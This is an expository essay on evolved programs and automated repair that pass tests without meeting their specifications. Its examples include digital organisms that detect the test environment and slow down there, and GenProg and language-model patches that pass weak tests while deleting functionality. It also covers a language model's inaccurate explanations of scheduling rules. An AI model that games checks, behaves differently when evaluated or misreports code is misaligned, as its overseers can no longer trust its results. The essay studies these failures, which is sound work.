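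Whenever a mutation occurred, Ofria's system paused, placed the mutant in a separate test environment and measured its copying rate. It deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. The rates stayed constant for a while, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The surviving organisms stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs and copied quickly when they received others.

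The filter itself created the advantage, because only mutants that were slow on the test inputs and fast elsewhere could both survive and spread. The filter removed mutants that were fast everywhere, while those that were slow everywhere survived but soon had fewer descendants than their rivals. An instruction whose effect depended on the input was enough to produce this behavior.

Ofria next gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment, so organisms could no longer tell the two apart. Copying rates still rose, though less than before. Some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up copying only part of the time, at random. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. One pass was enough, because the system tested only new mutants and not their exact copies. Testing each mutant ten times independently would have let such an organism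 through only about once in a thousand attempts. Ofria instead tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment and removed any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

### An oscillator that was a radio

All of these failures took place in software. Testing on real hardware removes simulation errors, but it also exposes the candidates to physical influences from the rest of the room. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady repeating signal on its own, from ten transistors and no capacitors. The target frequency was 25,000 cycles per second. The transistors sat on a board of programmable switches that he had built for such experiments.

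The fitness function was:

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the average strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies recorded, and k is a constant. The second term is largest when the frequency is steady and on target. The first term rewards any strong output, including noise. Layzell added it because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates, and runs that rewarded only oscillation had made no progress.

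Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. But an oscilloscope showed that some other high-scoring circuits had a weak output whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers instead of oscillating. They used the board's copper tracks, connected to an open switch, as an aerial. They scored well because the evaluator sampled the output for only two thousandths of a second, and the signals were steady enough over that time.

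Layzell had foreseen part of this problem. The fitness function gave no credit for frequencies below 60 cycles per second, so a circuit could not score by picking up the 50-cycle hum of the British mains. He had not considered that a circuit could pick up signals from the computers. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while the oscilloscope was connected, because current flowed to earth through it. One group of oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a neighbouring bench. Reloading these circuits restored them whether the iron was on or off, but only if the software set the switches in the original order, which suggests they depended on electrical charge left behind during loading.

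The radio failed as an oscillator, but Bird and Layzell regard it as a success because it was a new kind of sensor. They argue that a physical circuit can develop a truly new sense organ and a simulated one cannot, because the programmer must decide in advance which outside influences can affect the simulation. They knew of only one earlier device that had developed one, an electrochemical "ear" that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958.

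### Selection on the score alone

All these results occurred because selection depends on a candidate's score, even when the score doesn't match the specification. The mismatch can come from the fitness function, as with Sims's falling towers, or from the evaluator, as with Feldt's overflow. In Ofria's experiment, it came from the difference between the test and the environment where the organisms lived. If the undesired solution takes fewer lucky changes than the intended one, the search will usually reach it first.

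None of these candidates was intelligent or had aims, although Lehman and colleagues often write as though evolution were a mischievous opponent. The smallest of Feldt's 80 controllers was a formula of 17 parts, and the radio had ten transistors. A controller that triggered the overflow multiplied and divided a few numbers and produced a very high brake pressure. It had no representation of the simulator, so it could not have intended to deceive it.

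If someone had installed that controller on a runway, its simplicity would not have made it safe. Real forces do not overflow to zero, as the simulated ones did. The controller would have commanded enormous brake pressure, and unless the brakes limited it, the hook or cable could have broken or the deceleration could have injured the pilot. The harm would have come from people trusting the program's score and putting it in control of the brakes. The weakness of a search method, or of the programs it produces, is therefore not a sufficient reason to skip an independent check.

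A mechanical limit on brake pressure would prevent the worst of these forces even if nobody understood the program. It would not stop a controller from braking too gently, so the engineers would still need to test for overruns, preferably with a dead weight on a real cable.

Feldt became suspicious because the search produced such good controllers so quickly for a problem he believed to be hard. A controller found after a long search that triggered the overflow on only a few rare landings would have looked like an ordinary success. The collection recommends that people who use these methods examine how the best candidates behave as well as how they score, and study their own fitness functions as an adversary would.

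### What the anecdotes can establish

The stories show that such failures can happen in many kinds of system, but not how often they happen. The organisers chose them from submissions because they were interesting, and nobody knows how many uneventful runs there were. Even Bird and Layzell, who give the number of runs, do not say how many produced radios. Researchers have since measured such failure rates for evolved GPU programs.

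There is also a bias in the other direction, because a researcher who finds a fault in a fitness function usually repairs it, runs the search again and publishes only the final experiment. Lehman and colleagues say that experienced practitioners all know about these failures, yet they hardly appear in the academic literature. They think the most common source of surprise in the field is probably a gap between what people meant to select and what they did select. This is an informed opinion from people who have run many such searches.

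The collection is less reliable on details, particularly when it describes other people's work. It puts Feldt's braking system on an aircraft carrier, while his own papers put it on a runway. It also repeats the claim that Thompson's tone discriminator worked only at the temperature of his laboratory, although Thompson, who is not a co-author, had measured a wider working temperature range.

More than half of the titled stories describe valid solutions or parallels with biology, though researchers first suspected that some of these were failures. Babak Hodjat's system evolved a program to forward one of several input signals, but the program seemed to have too few rules to work. His team expected to find a bug in the scoring, so they tested every possible input, and the program was right every time. It needed fewer explicit rules because it relied on the order in which the software applied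 them. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved wheeled robots that reached a light by spinning towards it. This looked inefficient, but the spinning robots got stuck in corners less often than robots with the textbook design and coped better with differences between individual machines. An odd solution is therefore a reason to check further, since it may turn out to be valid.

### Five problems from AI safety

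*Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) connects these experiences to five problems that Dario Amodei and colleagues listed in 2016 for machine learning in general. Both papers use the example of an office-cleaning robot, but in Lehman's version the robot's controller has evolved.

| Problem | Meaning | How it could arise with the cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The candidate achieves the goal but damages something the score ignores | It knocks over a vase on its way to a mess |
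| Reward hacking | The candidate raises its score without achieving the goal | It earns points per mess cleaned, so it makes new messes |
| Scalable oversight | Accurate judgement costs too much to use on every candidate | A person only glances at the room, and the dirt is under the rug |
| Safe exploration | The search tries harmful behaviour before it finds good behaviour | It breaks vases while its controller is still improving |
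| Distributional shift | Conditions in use differ from those during the search | It meets a room unlike any it was evolved in |

Lehman gives Sims's falling creatures as the typical case of reward hacking. Krcah's jumpers also fit that description, and they illustrate the oversight problem because watching a few of them revealed what the easily computed numerical score did not capture. Thompson's circuit in a cold room is a mild case of distributional shift.

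Lehman observes that researchers usually deal with reward hacking by trial and error, and in a simulation the errors waste little more than time. Simulated worlds also tend to be too bare for side effects to occur, so a fitness function that works well in one has not been tested on whether it prevents harm to objects or people. One remedy he proposes is to let people choose which candidates breed, so that human judgement replaces some of the fixed score. But people soon tire of choosing, and a learned model of their preferences, which could make some of the choices for them, would be another approximate score.

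The risk rises when the search moves into the real world, for instance to adjust a walking robot that evolved in simulation. Each new candidate is then tested physically. Even if a controller has behaved safely so far, its mutated offspring may not, and the robot may fall on somebody before the evaluator has scored the new controller.

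## Evolved programs that grow far larger than their task requires

The smallest of Feldt's brake controllers had 17 parts, so an engineer could read it in a few minutes. Evolved programs seldom stay that small unless something limits their size. They usually keep growing long after their scores have almost stopped improving. Researchers call growth without a matching gain in fitness "bloat." It makes programs harder to read and weakens the tests that people rely on when they can't read a program.

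### A million generations on one short formula

William Langdon, a computer scientist at University College London, has spent years studying what happens when nobody stops an evolutionary run. Richard Lenski's experiment with bacteria, which were still improving after more than 70,000 generations, inspired this work. Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, ran a similar experiment with programs, using the standard exercise of finding a formula that matches x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² at 48 points between −1 and 1.

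The formulas could use x, 250 fixed constants, addition, subtraction, multiplication and protected division. Fitness was the average error over the 48 points, with no penalty for size. Parents came from tournaments of seven candidates, and crossover produced every child. Even after finding a good formula, a run continued until it reached a set number of generations or a tree outgrew the available memory.

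The evolved trees were much larger than necessary. Multiplying (x·x·x − x) by itself gives the target exactly, with a tree of 15 nodes, counting each operation and each x as one.

| Trees in population | Runs | Generations | Largest tree in each run | Runs within 0.01 of the target at all 48 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 | Fewer than 10,000 | 13 to 15 million nodes | 9 |
| 500 | 6 | 24,000 to 112,000 | 202 to 400 million nodes | 3 |
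| 48 | 11 | 143,000 to 1 million | Up to 397 million nodes, but tiny in one run | 0 |

The largest tree was more than 26 million times the size of the 15-node answer. In the runs with 4,000 trees, the average size grew by a factor of 2.2 to 3.8 each time the number of generations doubled, at least over the first thousand generations. The growth brought some benefit. These runs improved on their best result hundreds or thousands of times, by smaller and smaller amounts. One of the ten runs reached an average error of about a billionth, and the other nine ended between 0.00003 and 0.0007.

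The smallest populations did worst. In one run with 48 trees, the best candidate from generation 19 to generation 1,000,000 returned 0.0769947 for every x. Between −1 and 1 the target varies only from 0 to about 0.148, so a constant near the middle is never wrong by more than 0.08. Some earlier trees had come close to the target at more points, but their average error was worse, so they died out. The trees kept growing, and the largest reached 64 million nodes. In 90% of the generations all 48 trees had the same score, so even the very large ones did no better than a constant.

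*Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs that are lists of instructions instead of trees. The task was to predict a chaotic sequence of numbers. The programs grew to as many as 4 million instructions over up to 100,000 generations, and hundreds of small improvements typically still appeared late in the run.

### Why useless code accumulates

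The formula x + x·x from the first worked example has five nodes. Suppose a search also produced the 1,001-node formula x + x·x + (x − x)·S, where S is a formula of 991 nodes. Since x − x is zero, S contributes nothing, and both formulas get a perfect score.

The two formulas differ as parents because crossover cuts a tree at a random node. Every possible cut in the short formula falls on code that affects the output, while 991 of the 1,001 possible cuts in the long one fall on S, and the child still computes x² + x. About 99% of the long formula's children therefore keep the perfect score and inherit a useless branch, which may be bigger than before.

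In 1994, Walter Tackett credited this protection theory of bloat to Andrew Singleton. The theory assumes that crossover harms programs more often than it improves them, and *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) cites several studies that found this. However, a crossover cut that cannot damage a program cannot improve it either.

Langdon and Riccardo Poli argued in 1997 that bloat would occur even without this protection. For almost any behaviour, there are far more long programs that produce it than short ones. In the example, replacing S with any other 991-node formula would give another program with a perfect score. Once a search has a good score and rarely finds a better one, it moves among equally good programs, nearly all of which are long.

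The crossover-bias theory attributes program growth to the uneven sizes of the children that crossover produces. When two parents swap branches, the total number of nodes stays the same, so crossover by itself does not change the average size, but it does spread the sizes out. Two five-node parents can produce one child with a single node and another with nine. No single node can compute x² + x, so selection removes the small child and keeps the large one. The average size then rises, and the next swaps start from larger parents.

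Each of these theories depends on selection, and so does bloat. Tackett found that programs grew in proportion to the strength of selection and did not bloat at all when the search ignored fitness. This fits Langdon's long runs, including one with 500 trees in which the whole population had the same score in 30% of the generations. When all scores are equal, selection has no effect and tree sizes drift up or down by chance. But a very small difference in scores is enough to restart the growth. After the last improvement in that run, an average of less than one tree per generation scored worse than the rest, yet the average size still doubled within 3,000 generations.

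Langdon's earlier runs on a Boolean logic problem, in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017), suggested that bloat has a limit. The trees became so large that crossover hardly ever altered the small working core next to the output, and whole populations kept identical scores for many generations. None of this evidence can settle which theory of bloat matters most, because they all predict that growth stops when scores are equal.

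### Changes that never reach the output

Software can find and delete a branch that is multiplied by zero, at least in simple cases. But Langdon has found that code in a deeply nested program may have no visible effect even when it isn't cancelled out in this way.

In *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2022) evolved ten programs to generate the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. After 1,000 generations, the programs had between 771 and 131,159 nodes, and five of them gave the first 20 numbers without error. Langdon then corrupted the value at every node in the ten programs, one at a time, as the programs ran, and checked the output on all 20 cases, for a total of more than 9.7 million trials. When he replaced the value with a random whole number, 99.7% of the outputs stayed the same. Adding 1 to the value had almost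 the same result.

The corrupted values that affected the output were close to it in the program's nesting. Each extra level of nesting reduced the chance of an effect by between 18% and 28%, and no corruption that started more than 31 levels down changed the score. Some corruptions stopped at a multiplication by zero. Most of the others stopped at a function that looks up one of the program's earlier answers and returns a default value if the request is invalid. When a corruption changed one invalid request into another, the function returned the same default.

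More generally, most operations lose information. Both 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 give 8, and no later step can recover which pair was added. Rounding loses information too. Suppose a fault changes a value from 0.892 to 0.992, and the program then multiplies it by 0.01 four times and adds 1. The difference of 0.1 shrinks to a billionth, and an ordinary 32-bit number keeps only about seven digits, so rounding erases the fault's effect.

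A change inside a large program can leave its output unaffected even if the program never evolved. In *Dissipative Polynomials*, Langdon, Petke and Clark (2021) generated ten random polynomials of 25,001 nodes, using only addition and multiplication and no constant equal to zero. They replaced one randomly chosen branch in each and compared the outputs before and after at 1,001 points. Nine of the changes made no difference at any point. The tenth, which was the closest to the output, altered 26 of the 1,001 results very slightly.

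Changes to the code of human-written software can also leave its output the same. In *Deep Mutations have Little Impact*, Langdon altered the C code of an image-processing program, and more than half of the altered versions compiled and produced identical output. Apart from errors that the program itself detected, almost no change deeper than 30 nested functions had any effect outside the program.

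Programs that absorb errors like this are robust, but a tester who looks only at the output may miss a fault deep inside. Running more tests does not help much. Langdon and colleagues suggest that the depth needed to hide a change grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, so ten times as many tests would reach only a fixed number of levels deeper. *Deep Genetic Programming Trees are Robust* (Langdon, 2022) found that deep changes seldom affected fitness even with 1,501 tests.

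A fault that never affects the output is harmless, but one that stays hidden on the test inputs and shows up on others is dangerous. Langdon corrupted the Fibonacci programs only on the 20 cases that had guided their evolution, so his figure of 99.7% does not measure how common such faults are. But they are easy to construct. Suppose the useless branch S in the earlier example starts with x and squares it seven times in succession. Between −1 and 1 this gives an ordinary number, and multiplying it by x − x removes it. At x = 2 it gives 2¹²⁸, which is too large for a 32-bit number, so the computer records it as infinity. Zero times infinity is undefined in standard computer arithmetic, so the whole program returns an error value instead of 6. Tests between −1 and 1 would all miss this fault, but deleting S removes it. Simplifying an evolved program before using it is therefore worthwhile,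 provided that the simplified version is tested again.

Langdon (2024) recommends placing many checks close together in software, so that they catch a bug's effects before those effects travel far. He points out that software companies already prefer to test modules separately. This is hard to apply to a bloated program, because a check on an intermediate value is useful only if somebody knows what the value should be. The author of a sorting routine knows that its output should be in order, but nobody knows what node 200,000 of an evolved tree should produce.

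### The case for evolved formulas that people can read

Many researchers recommend genetic programming as a remedy for opaque software because it can produce a formula made of familiar operations, whereas a neural network stores what it has learned in many numbers that mean little individually. Zhou and Hu (2023) go further and say in *Evolutionary Approaches to Explainable Machine Learning* that an explanation evolved from interpretable components will itself be interpretable.

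Langdon's trees are a counterexample. They contain only x, constants and the four basic arithmetic operations, but reading the largest one at a node per second would take more than twelve years. So when a problem has a simple solution, whether genetic programming is a black box depends largely on whether the search keeps its programs small.

Researchers can keep programs small by adding a penalty for each node to the error, a method called parsimony pressure. The four-point example, where the correct rule is x² + x and lower scores are better, shows how this works.

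| Formula | Nodes | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 14 |
| 3·x | 3 | 4 |
| x + x·x | 5 | 0 |
| x + x·x + (x − x)·S | 1,001 | 0 |

Even a tiny penalty per node makes the five-node formula beat the one with 1,001 nodes. But if the penalty is between 2 and 5 points per node, 3·x gets the best score although it is wrong, and above 5 points, x alone does. Whoever runs the search has to choose a penalty without knowing how large the right answer is.

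Multi-objective search avoids this choice by treating error and size as separate goals. It drops a formula only if another is at least as good on both and better on at least one. In the table, it would keep the first three formulas and drop the last, because x + x·x is equally accurate and much smaller. The remaining formulas form a trade-off curve, and a person can then decide how much extra reading a gain in accuracy is worth.

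Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits a set of data, and a large benchmark called SRBench compares methods for it on accuracy and size. As of April 2022, several of these methods produced formulas with more than 100 components on average. In *Less is More*, Virgolin, Medvet and colleagues (2022) judged from experience that formulas of this size are too large to interpret. They called on the field to look for the most accurate formula within a limited size. That requires new ways of varying candidates, because ordinary crossover swaps whole blocks of code, which makes formulas grow and works badly on small ones. Their method, GP-GOMEA, achieved some of the benchmark's best compromises between accuracy and size.

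The number of components is only a rough measure of how readable a formula is. In their work with hospitals, Virgolin and colleagues needed several sessions with users to establish what those users wanted from a model. They suggest learning from each user which formulas they find easy to interpret, and ask for user studies to check whether the results help in practice. A direct test would be to give people a formula and new inputs and count how often they correctly predict the output.

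A formula may be wrong even if people can predict its output perfectly. The formula 3·x is easier to read than x + x·x, and the constant 0.0769947 from Langdon's failed run is easier still. Reading a formula shows what it computes, but someone still has to compare that with the specification. This is much easier with a short formula, because an engineer can see where it might divide by zero, prove things about it with algebra, or notice that it ignores a quantity that ought to matter.

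### Explanations written by a language model

When an evolved program is too complicated to read easily, a language model can describe it in plain words. *EvoSpeak* (Xu, Liu and Ong, 2025) tried this on rules for scheduling work in a simulated factory. Each rule gives every option a priority based on quantities such as queue length, job importance and time left before the deadline. EvoSpeak uses the language model only before and after an ordinary evolutionary run, whereas in AlphaEvolve a language model writes readable candidates during the search. ChatGPT first uses existing evolved rules to write new ones for the starting population. Genetic programming then runs for 50 generations, and ChatGPT explains the best rule.

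The model-written starting rules helped the search a little. EvoSpeak did significantly better than ordinary genetic programming in three of six tests with a single goal, and no differently to a significant degree in the rest. In one of the three, the average time a job spent in the factory fell from 571.0 to 564.8. But the starting rules tended to be longer than the random ones they replaced. Xu and colleagues limited the depth of the trees to eight, but a tree with eight levels can still hold 255 nodes. They did not want to restrict size too severely, because that can make the population less varied or discard useful code too early.

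The explanations are less reliable. In the one example that Xu and colleagues print, ChatGPT analyses several existing rules and describes one, i3, as using transport times and slack, the spare time a job has before its deadline. The rule, printed beside the explanation, does use transport time, but it contains neither slack nor the due date. Another rule, i4, subtracts a queue's length from itself, which always gives zero, and multiplies the result by another expression. In one place the rule adds this product to something else, which has no effect, so that code is as useless as the branch S. The explanation omits this and describes the rule only as balancing waiting time, job weight and remaining work.

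Xu and colleagues planned to assess the explanations for clarity, usefulness and faithfulness to the rules, but they report no measurement of faithfulness and no study with users. They acknowledge that the language model may introduce inaccuracies. Ferreira and colleagues, who evolve short formulas to explain other models, measure faithfulness by comparing the formula's answers with the model's on a sample of nearby inputs. An explanation in words gives no answers that a computer can compare directly, but it can still be tested. A program could check whether each quantity the explanation mentions appears in the rule, which would have caught the mistake about i3. People could also read only the explanation, predict what the rule will do in new situations, and compare their predictions with its actual choices. Someone who believed the explanation of i3 would expect the rule to treat an urgent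 job differently from one with time to spare, but the rule would give both the same priority if they were otherwise alike.

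## Evolved software repairs that passed their tests and were wrong

The best-documented evolved solutions that were short and readable but wrong come from automated program repair, in which software tries to fix bugs in other software. The repair tool GenProg used genetic programming to write patches, small changes to source code. In 2012 its developers reported that it had repaired more than half of a large set of real bugs for about $8 each. Three years later, another group examined the patches and found that only five were correct.

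### How GenProg builds a patch

GenProg starts with a faulty program and its test suite, the automatic tests the program's developers use to check it. At least one test must fail because of the bug. The tests that already pass represent behaviour the patch should preserve.

To choose where to make changes, GenProg gives each statement (a single instruction in the program) a weight of 1 if it runs only during failing tests, 0.1 if it also runs during passing ones, and 0 if no test reaches it. It picks a statement at random according to these weights, then deletes it, replaces it with another, or inserts another in front of it. Every statement it adds is a copy of one from elsewhere in the same program. The idea is that a programmer who forgot a check in one place has probably written it correctly in another.

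Each candidate is a list of such edits. Crossover joins the lists of two parents and drops each edit with a probability of one half. To score a candidate, the evaluator runs the tests that the original program failed and a random tenth of those it passed. The score is the number of tests the candidate passes, with the originally failing tests counting double. If the score is perfect, the evaluator runs the whole suite, and GenProg accepts the candidate if it passes every test.

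In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues tested GenProg on 105 bugs from eight open-source programs, which together had 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. GenProg ran ten parallel searches for each bug, each with 40 candidates and at most ten generations. It found passing patches for 55 bugs. Renting the computers cost $403, or $7.32 per passing patch, and a successful repair took 96 minutes on average.

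The researchers compared two of the patches with the developers' own fixes and found that they had the same logical effect. One patch removed 17 lines of special date handling from Python, as the human fix had done. Running all the searches to the end produced 318 different patches, and the researchers wrote that they had not inspected all of them. They also said that developers would need to check any patch before using it.

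### What the patches did

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues obtained the published patches, applied each one and compared the program's outputs with the right answers. They called a patch plausible if it gave the right output on every test in the suite, and correct if it also repaired the bug.

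| GenProg's results | Patches | Bugs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as passing every test | 414 | 55 |
| Plausible | 110 | 18 |
| Correct | 5 | 2 |

The other 304 patches passed because of faults in the evaluator. For libtiff, a library that handles image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program reported that it had finished normally, and did not check the image. As a result, 137 of the 155 libtiff patches passed. For PHP, a programming language for websites, the script that judged each candidate was written in PHP, and the evaluator ran it on the patched copy of PHP. A bad patch could therefore crash the script, and the evaluator counted a crash as a pass.

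Fixing the evaluator would have removed those 304 patches but left 105 that were plausible and wrong. Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or making a function return early. To see how a deletion can pass the tests, suppose a program crashes when it computes the average of an empty list. A correct patch might check for empty lists. Deleting the line that computes the average also stops the crash, and this patch passes every test if none of them checks the average of a non-empty list.

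Qi and colleagues repeatedly found patches that removed a faulty feature that only one test used. A patch for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files. A bug in libtiff was in a badly written check for integer overflow, the same kind of rollover that gave Feldt's brake controllers their perfect scores. The patches removed the check, which reopened an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the machine.

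These patches were easy to understand. Many amounted to deleting one line, and a programmer who knew the software could have spotted the problem quickly. An earlier study had found that people could maintain GenProg's patches as accurately as human-written ones and with less effort. Qi and colleagues note that this is less surprising given that most of the patches only delete something. The study's participants answered questions about maintaining the code, and the published results don't indicate that any of them noticed the patches were wrong.

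The researchers built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to test how much the evolutionary search contributed. Kali forces a condition to be always true or always false, inserts an early return, or deletes a statement, trying these options in a fixed order with no evolution. Of the 105 bugs, Kali found plausible patches for 27 and correct ones for three, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct ones for two. On these bugs, GenProg's mutation, crossover and selection did no better than simply removing functionality in a fixed order.

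The researchers also reran GenProg with a repaired evaluator and extra tests that exposed every earlier wrong patch. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After the researchers added tests for those, it produced none. The better tests did not lead the search to correct patches, but they stopped it from returning wrong ones that someone might have installed.

The search probably found nothing better for two reasons. First, few correct patches can be assembled from copies of existing statements. A later tool's search space contained correct patches for 20 of these bugs, but GenProg's contained only three of those patches. Second, the fitness function gave little guidance. Most of the bugs had a single failing test, so the unpatched program already passed every other test, and no patch could score between it and a finished repair. *Patch Quality and Diversity of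 Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020) adds that tests generally only pass or fail, so a nearly correct patch can score no better than one that is far from correct. Thompson's first circuit experiments had failed for much the same reason.

### The dispute over the count

*Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) attributes the gap between 55 repairs and two partly to the two studies' different definitions of a repair, and partly to subjective judgement and bugs whose intended behaviour is unclear. That caution is fair in general but cannot explain much of this gap, because Qi and colleagues supplied a test for every plausible patch they called wrong, which the patch fails and the developers' own version passes. The patches they called correct all behaved like the developers' fixes. They also raise a criticism of their own count. By their reading, 36 of the 105 "bugs" were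 deliberate changes to what the software does, so no tool could have been expected to repair them.

The Java study's version of GenProg correctly repaired only 5 of 224 bugs, but the other tools in the comparison failed on four of those five.

GenProg's developers accepted much of the criticism. On the website for their bug collection, UMass' *ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, they thank Qi and colleagues and agree that some of the test suites, particularly libtiff's, are too weak to support strong claims about correctness. They explain that they used each project's own tests because they did not know enough to reconstruct what its programmers intended. In 2017 they published another note that included results with other evaluators.

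Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues had also measured how weak the tests were. Their 2015 paper, *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, reports that libtiff's tests run only 25% of the statements in the modules that contain the bugs, compared with 80% for PHP. The paper extends the collection to 185 bugs but still counts a bug as repaired whenever a patch passes the tests. By that measure, GenProg repaired 90. The paper offers these results as a baseline for other researchers and warns that tests are flawed as partial specifications, but a reader who looked only at the results table would see a success rate of almost half.

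### Tests that the search had not seen

Reading patches takes skill and time, so Smith, Barr and colleagues, including Claire Le Goues of the GenProg team, measured correctness with held-out tests in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015). They used faulty programs that students had submitted in a beginners' C programming course. The six assignments were tiny, such as finding the median of three numbers, and the instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and a program generated most of the other to exercise every branch of a correct solution.

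GenProg found patches that passed all the instructor's tests for 466 of 778 faulty programs. When the researchers ran the patched programs on the second set of tests, the median patch passed 75%. If a program had passed most of its tests before the repair, GenProg was about as likely to break something as to fix it.

More thorough tests led to better patches, and so did tests written by a person. When the researchers gave GenProg the generated tests instead and held out the human-written ones, its patches did much worse on the held-out tests. Removing unnecessary edits from the patches did not reduce the overfitting.

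The students overfitted too. They could see how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, and many stopped at a version that passed those tests but failed some of the others. GenProg did no worse than the students. The programs are far smaller than libtiff or PHP, so the 75% figure should not be applied to large software, but the comparison suggests that working towards a fixed set of tests causes overfitting whether a person or a program does the work.

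### Why a search weakens the tests it uses

The rule of three does not apply to tests that steered the search, and a little arithmetic shows how much difference the steering makes.

Suppose a wrong program has an even chance of passing each of 20 independent tests. Its chance of passing all 20 is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. If someone writes a single program without looking at the tests, and it was as likely to be right as wrong before testing, then passing all 20 makes it about a million times more likely to be right than wrong.

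Now suppose a search tries many wrong candidates and one right one, and keeps whatever passes. If N is the number of wrong candidates, p their chance of passing one test and n the number of tests, then N × pⁿ wrong candidates survive on average, along with the right one. Over many such searches, the share of survivors that are right is

1 / (1 + N × pⁿ)

| Wrong candidates tried | Wrong survivors of 20 tests, on average | Share of survivors that are right |
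|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 1 million | 0.95 | 51% |
| 100 million | 95 | 1% |

Every row uses the same tests, and every surviving program passed all of them. The rows differ only in how many other candidates the search rejected. Anyone who receives an evolved program with a list of passed tests therefore also needs to know how many candidates the search tried. A formal proof is equally strong evidence however large the search, because no wrong candidate can be proved correct.

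In this idealised case, each extra test halves the number of wrong survivors, so seven more tests make up for a search a hundred times larger. Another option is to run 20 new tests on the 95 wrong survivors. The chance that any of them would pass all 20 is about one in 11,000. This check works only if the new tests stay out of the search. If their results are fed back and the search continues until something passes them too, they become part of the selection, and the same arithmetic applies to all 40 tests.

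GenProg's failures show where the idealisation breaks down. Its ten searches tried only about 4,000 candidates per bug, and many of its programs had hundreds of tests. If each wrong patch had an even chance of passing each test, independently of the others, practically none would have survived. Many did survive because their chances were far from even. A patch that deletes a feature passes every test that never uses the feature. For such tests, p in the formula is 1, so raising n by adding more of them does not make the patch any more likely to be caught.

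Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, counted how many plausible patches, meaning those that pass the tests, are correct. They took the 69 real bugs in GenProg's collection and enumerated the patches that two newer tools, SPR and Prophet, could reach under 16 settings. For 45 of the bugs, they found no correct patch under any setting. Of the other 24, 15 had at most one correct patch under any one setting, and no bug had more than four. In 12 hours, the tools could typically reach hundreds of times as many plausible patches as correct ones, and sometimes a thousand times as many. For PHP the ratio was only in the tens, which Long and Rinard attributed to a test suite at least ten times larger than any other project's.

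They also gave the tools more statements to edit and more kinds of edit to try. The larger search spaces contained correct patches for more bugs, yet the tools often repaired fewer of them. This was partly because every extra candidate takes time to test, and partly because of the effect in the table above. The tools found more wrong patches that passed the tests, and found them before the correct one.

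### Repair tools that use more than the tests

When tests can't distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones, a repair tool needs another source of information. SPR orders its candidate patches by hand-written rules. Prophet learns from a large collection of past human fixes which features correct patches tend to have, and tries the most promising candidates first. The tools' standard search space contained correct patches for 19 of the 69 bugs. The first patch to pass the tests was correct for 11 of those 19 with SPR and for 15 with Prophet, while GenProg had produced a correct patch for one of the 69. Both tools used the same tests as before, so the gain came from choosing better candidates and trying them in a better order.

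An older tool, ClearView, observes a program while it runs correctly and records conditions that always hold, such as a certain number never going below zero. It then writes patches that enforce those conditions when an attack breaks them. Qi and colleagues judged that ClearView successfully patched nine of the ten security holes its developers had tried it on, and that at least four of those patches were fully correct. Its task is easier than GenProg's because it handles a narrower class of faults.

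Other researchers have tried to filter patches after the search. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017) explains that this is difficult because a computer can easily generate new inputs for a program but not the correct outputs. The paper therefore proposes estimating which of the patches that pass the tests are likely to be wrong and rejecting them, even at the risk of losing some correct ones. This is sensible when a wrong patch does more harm than a missing one, as it does for a security check.

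### Patches written by language models

Language models now also write patches, usually without an evolutionary search. Researchers often compare them on SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports from open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code, but not the tests used to judge its patch. This removes the most direct form of selection, but selection returns if a tool writes dozens of patches for one bug and keeps the first that passes some visible tests.

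Passing patches from language models are wrong far less often than GenProg's, but the rate is still substantial. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined patches from three leading tools. Of these, 7.8% were counted as correct although they failed the project's full test suite. Newly generated tests showed that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the developers' fixes. A difference is not always a mistake, since a problem report can leave several behaviours open, but on inspection 28.6% of the differing patches were certainly wrong. These faults together had raised the tools' reported success rates by 6.2 percentage points.

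*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write extra tests for the same benchmark. These tests exposed 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had recorded as passes. The corrections affected 24.4% of the leaderboard entries for SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks people had checked by hand, and 40.9% of those for SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version.

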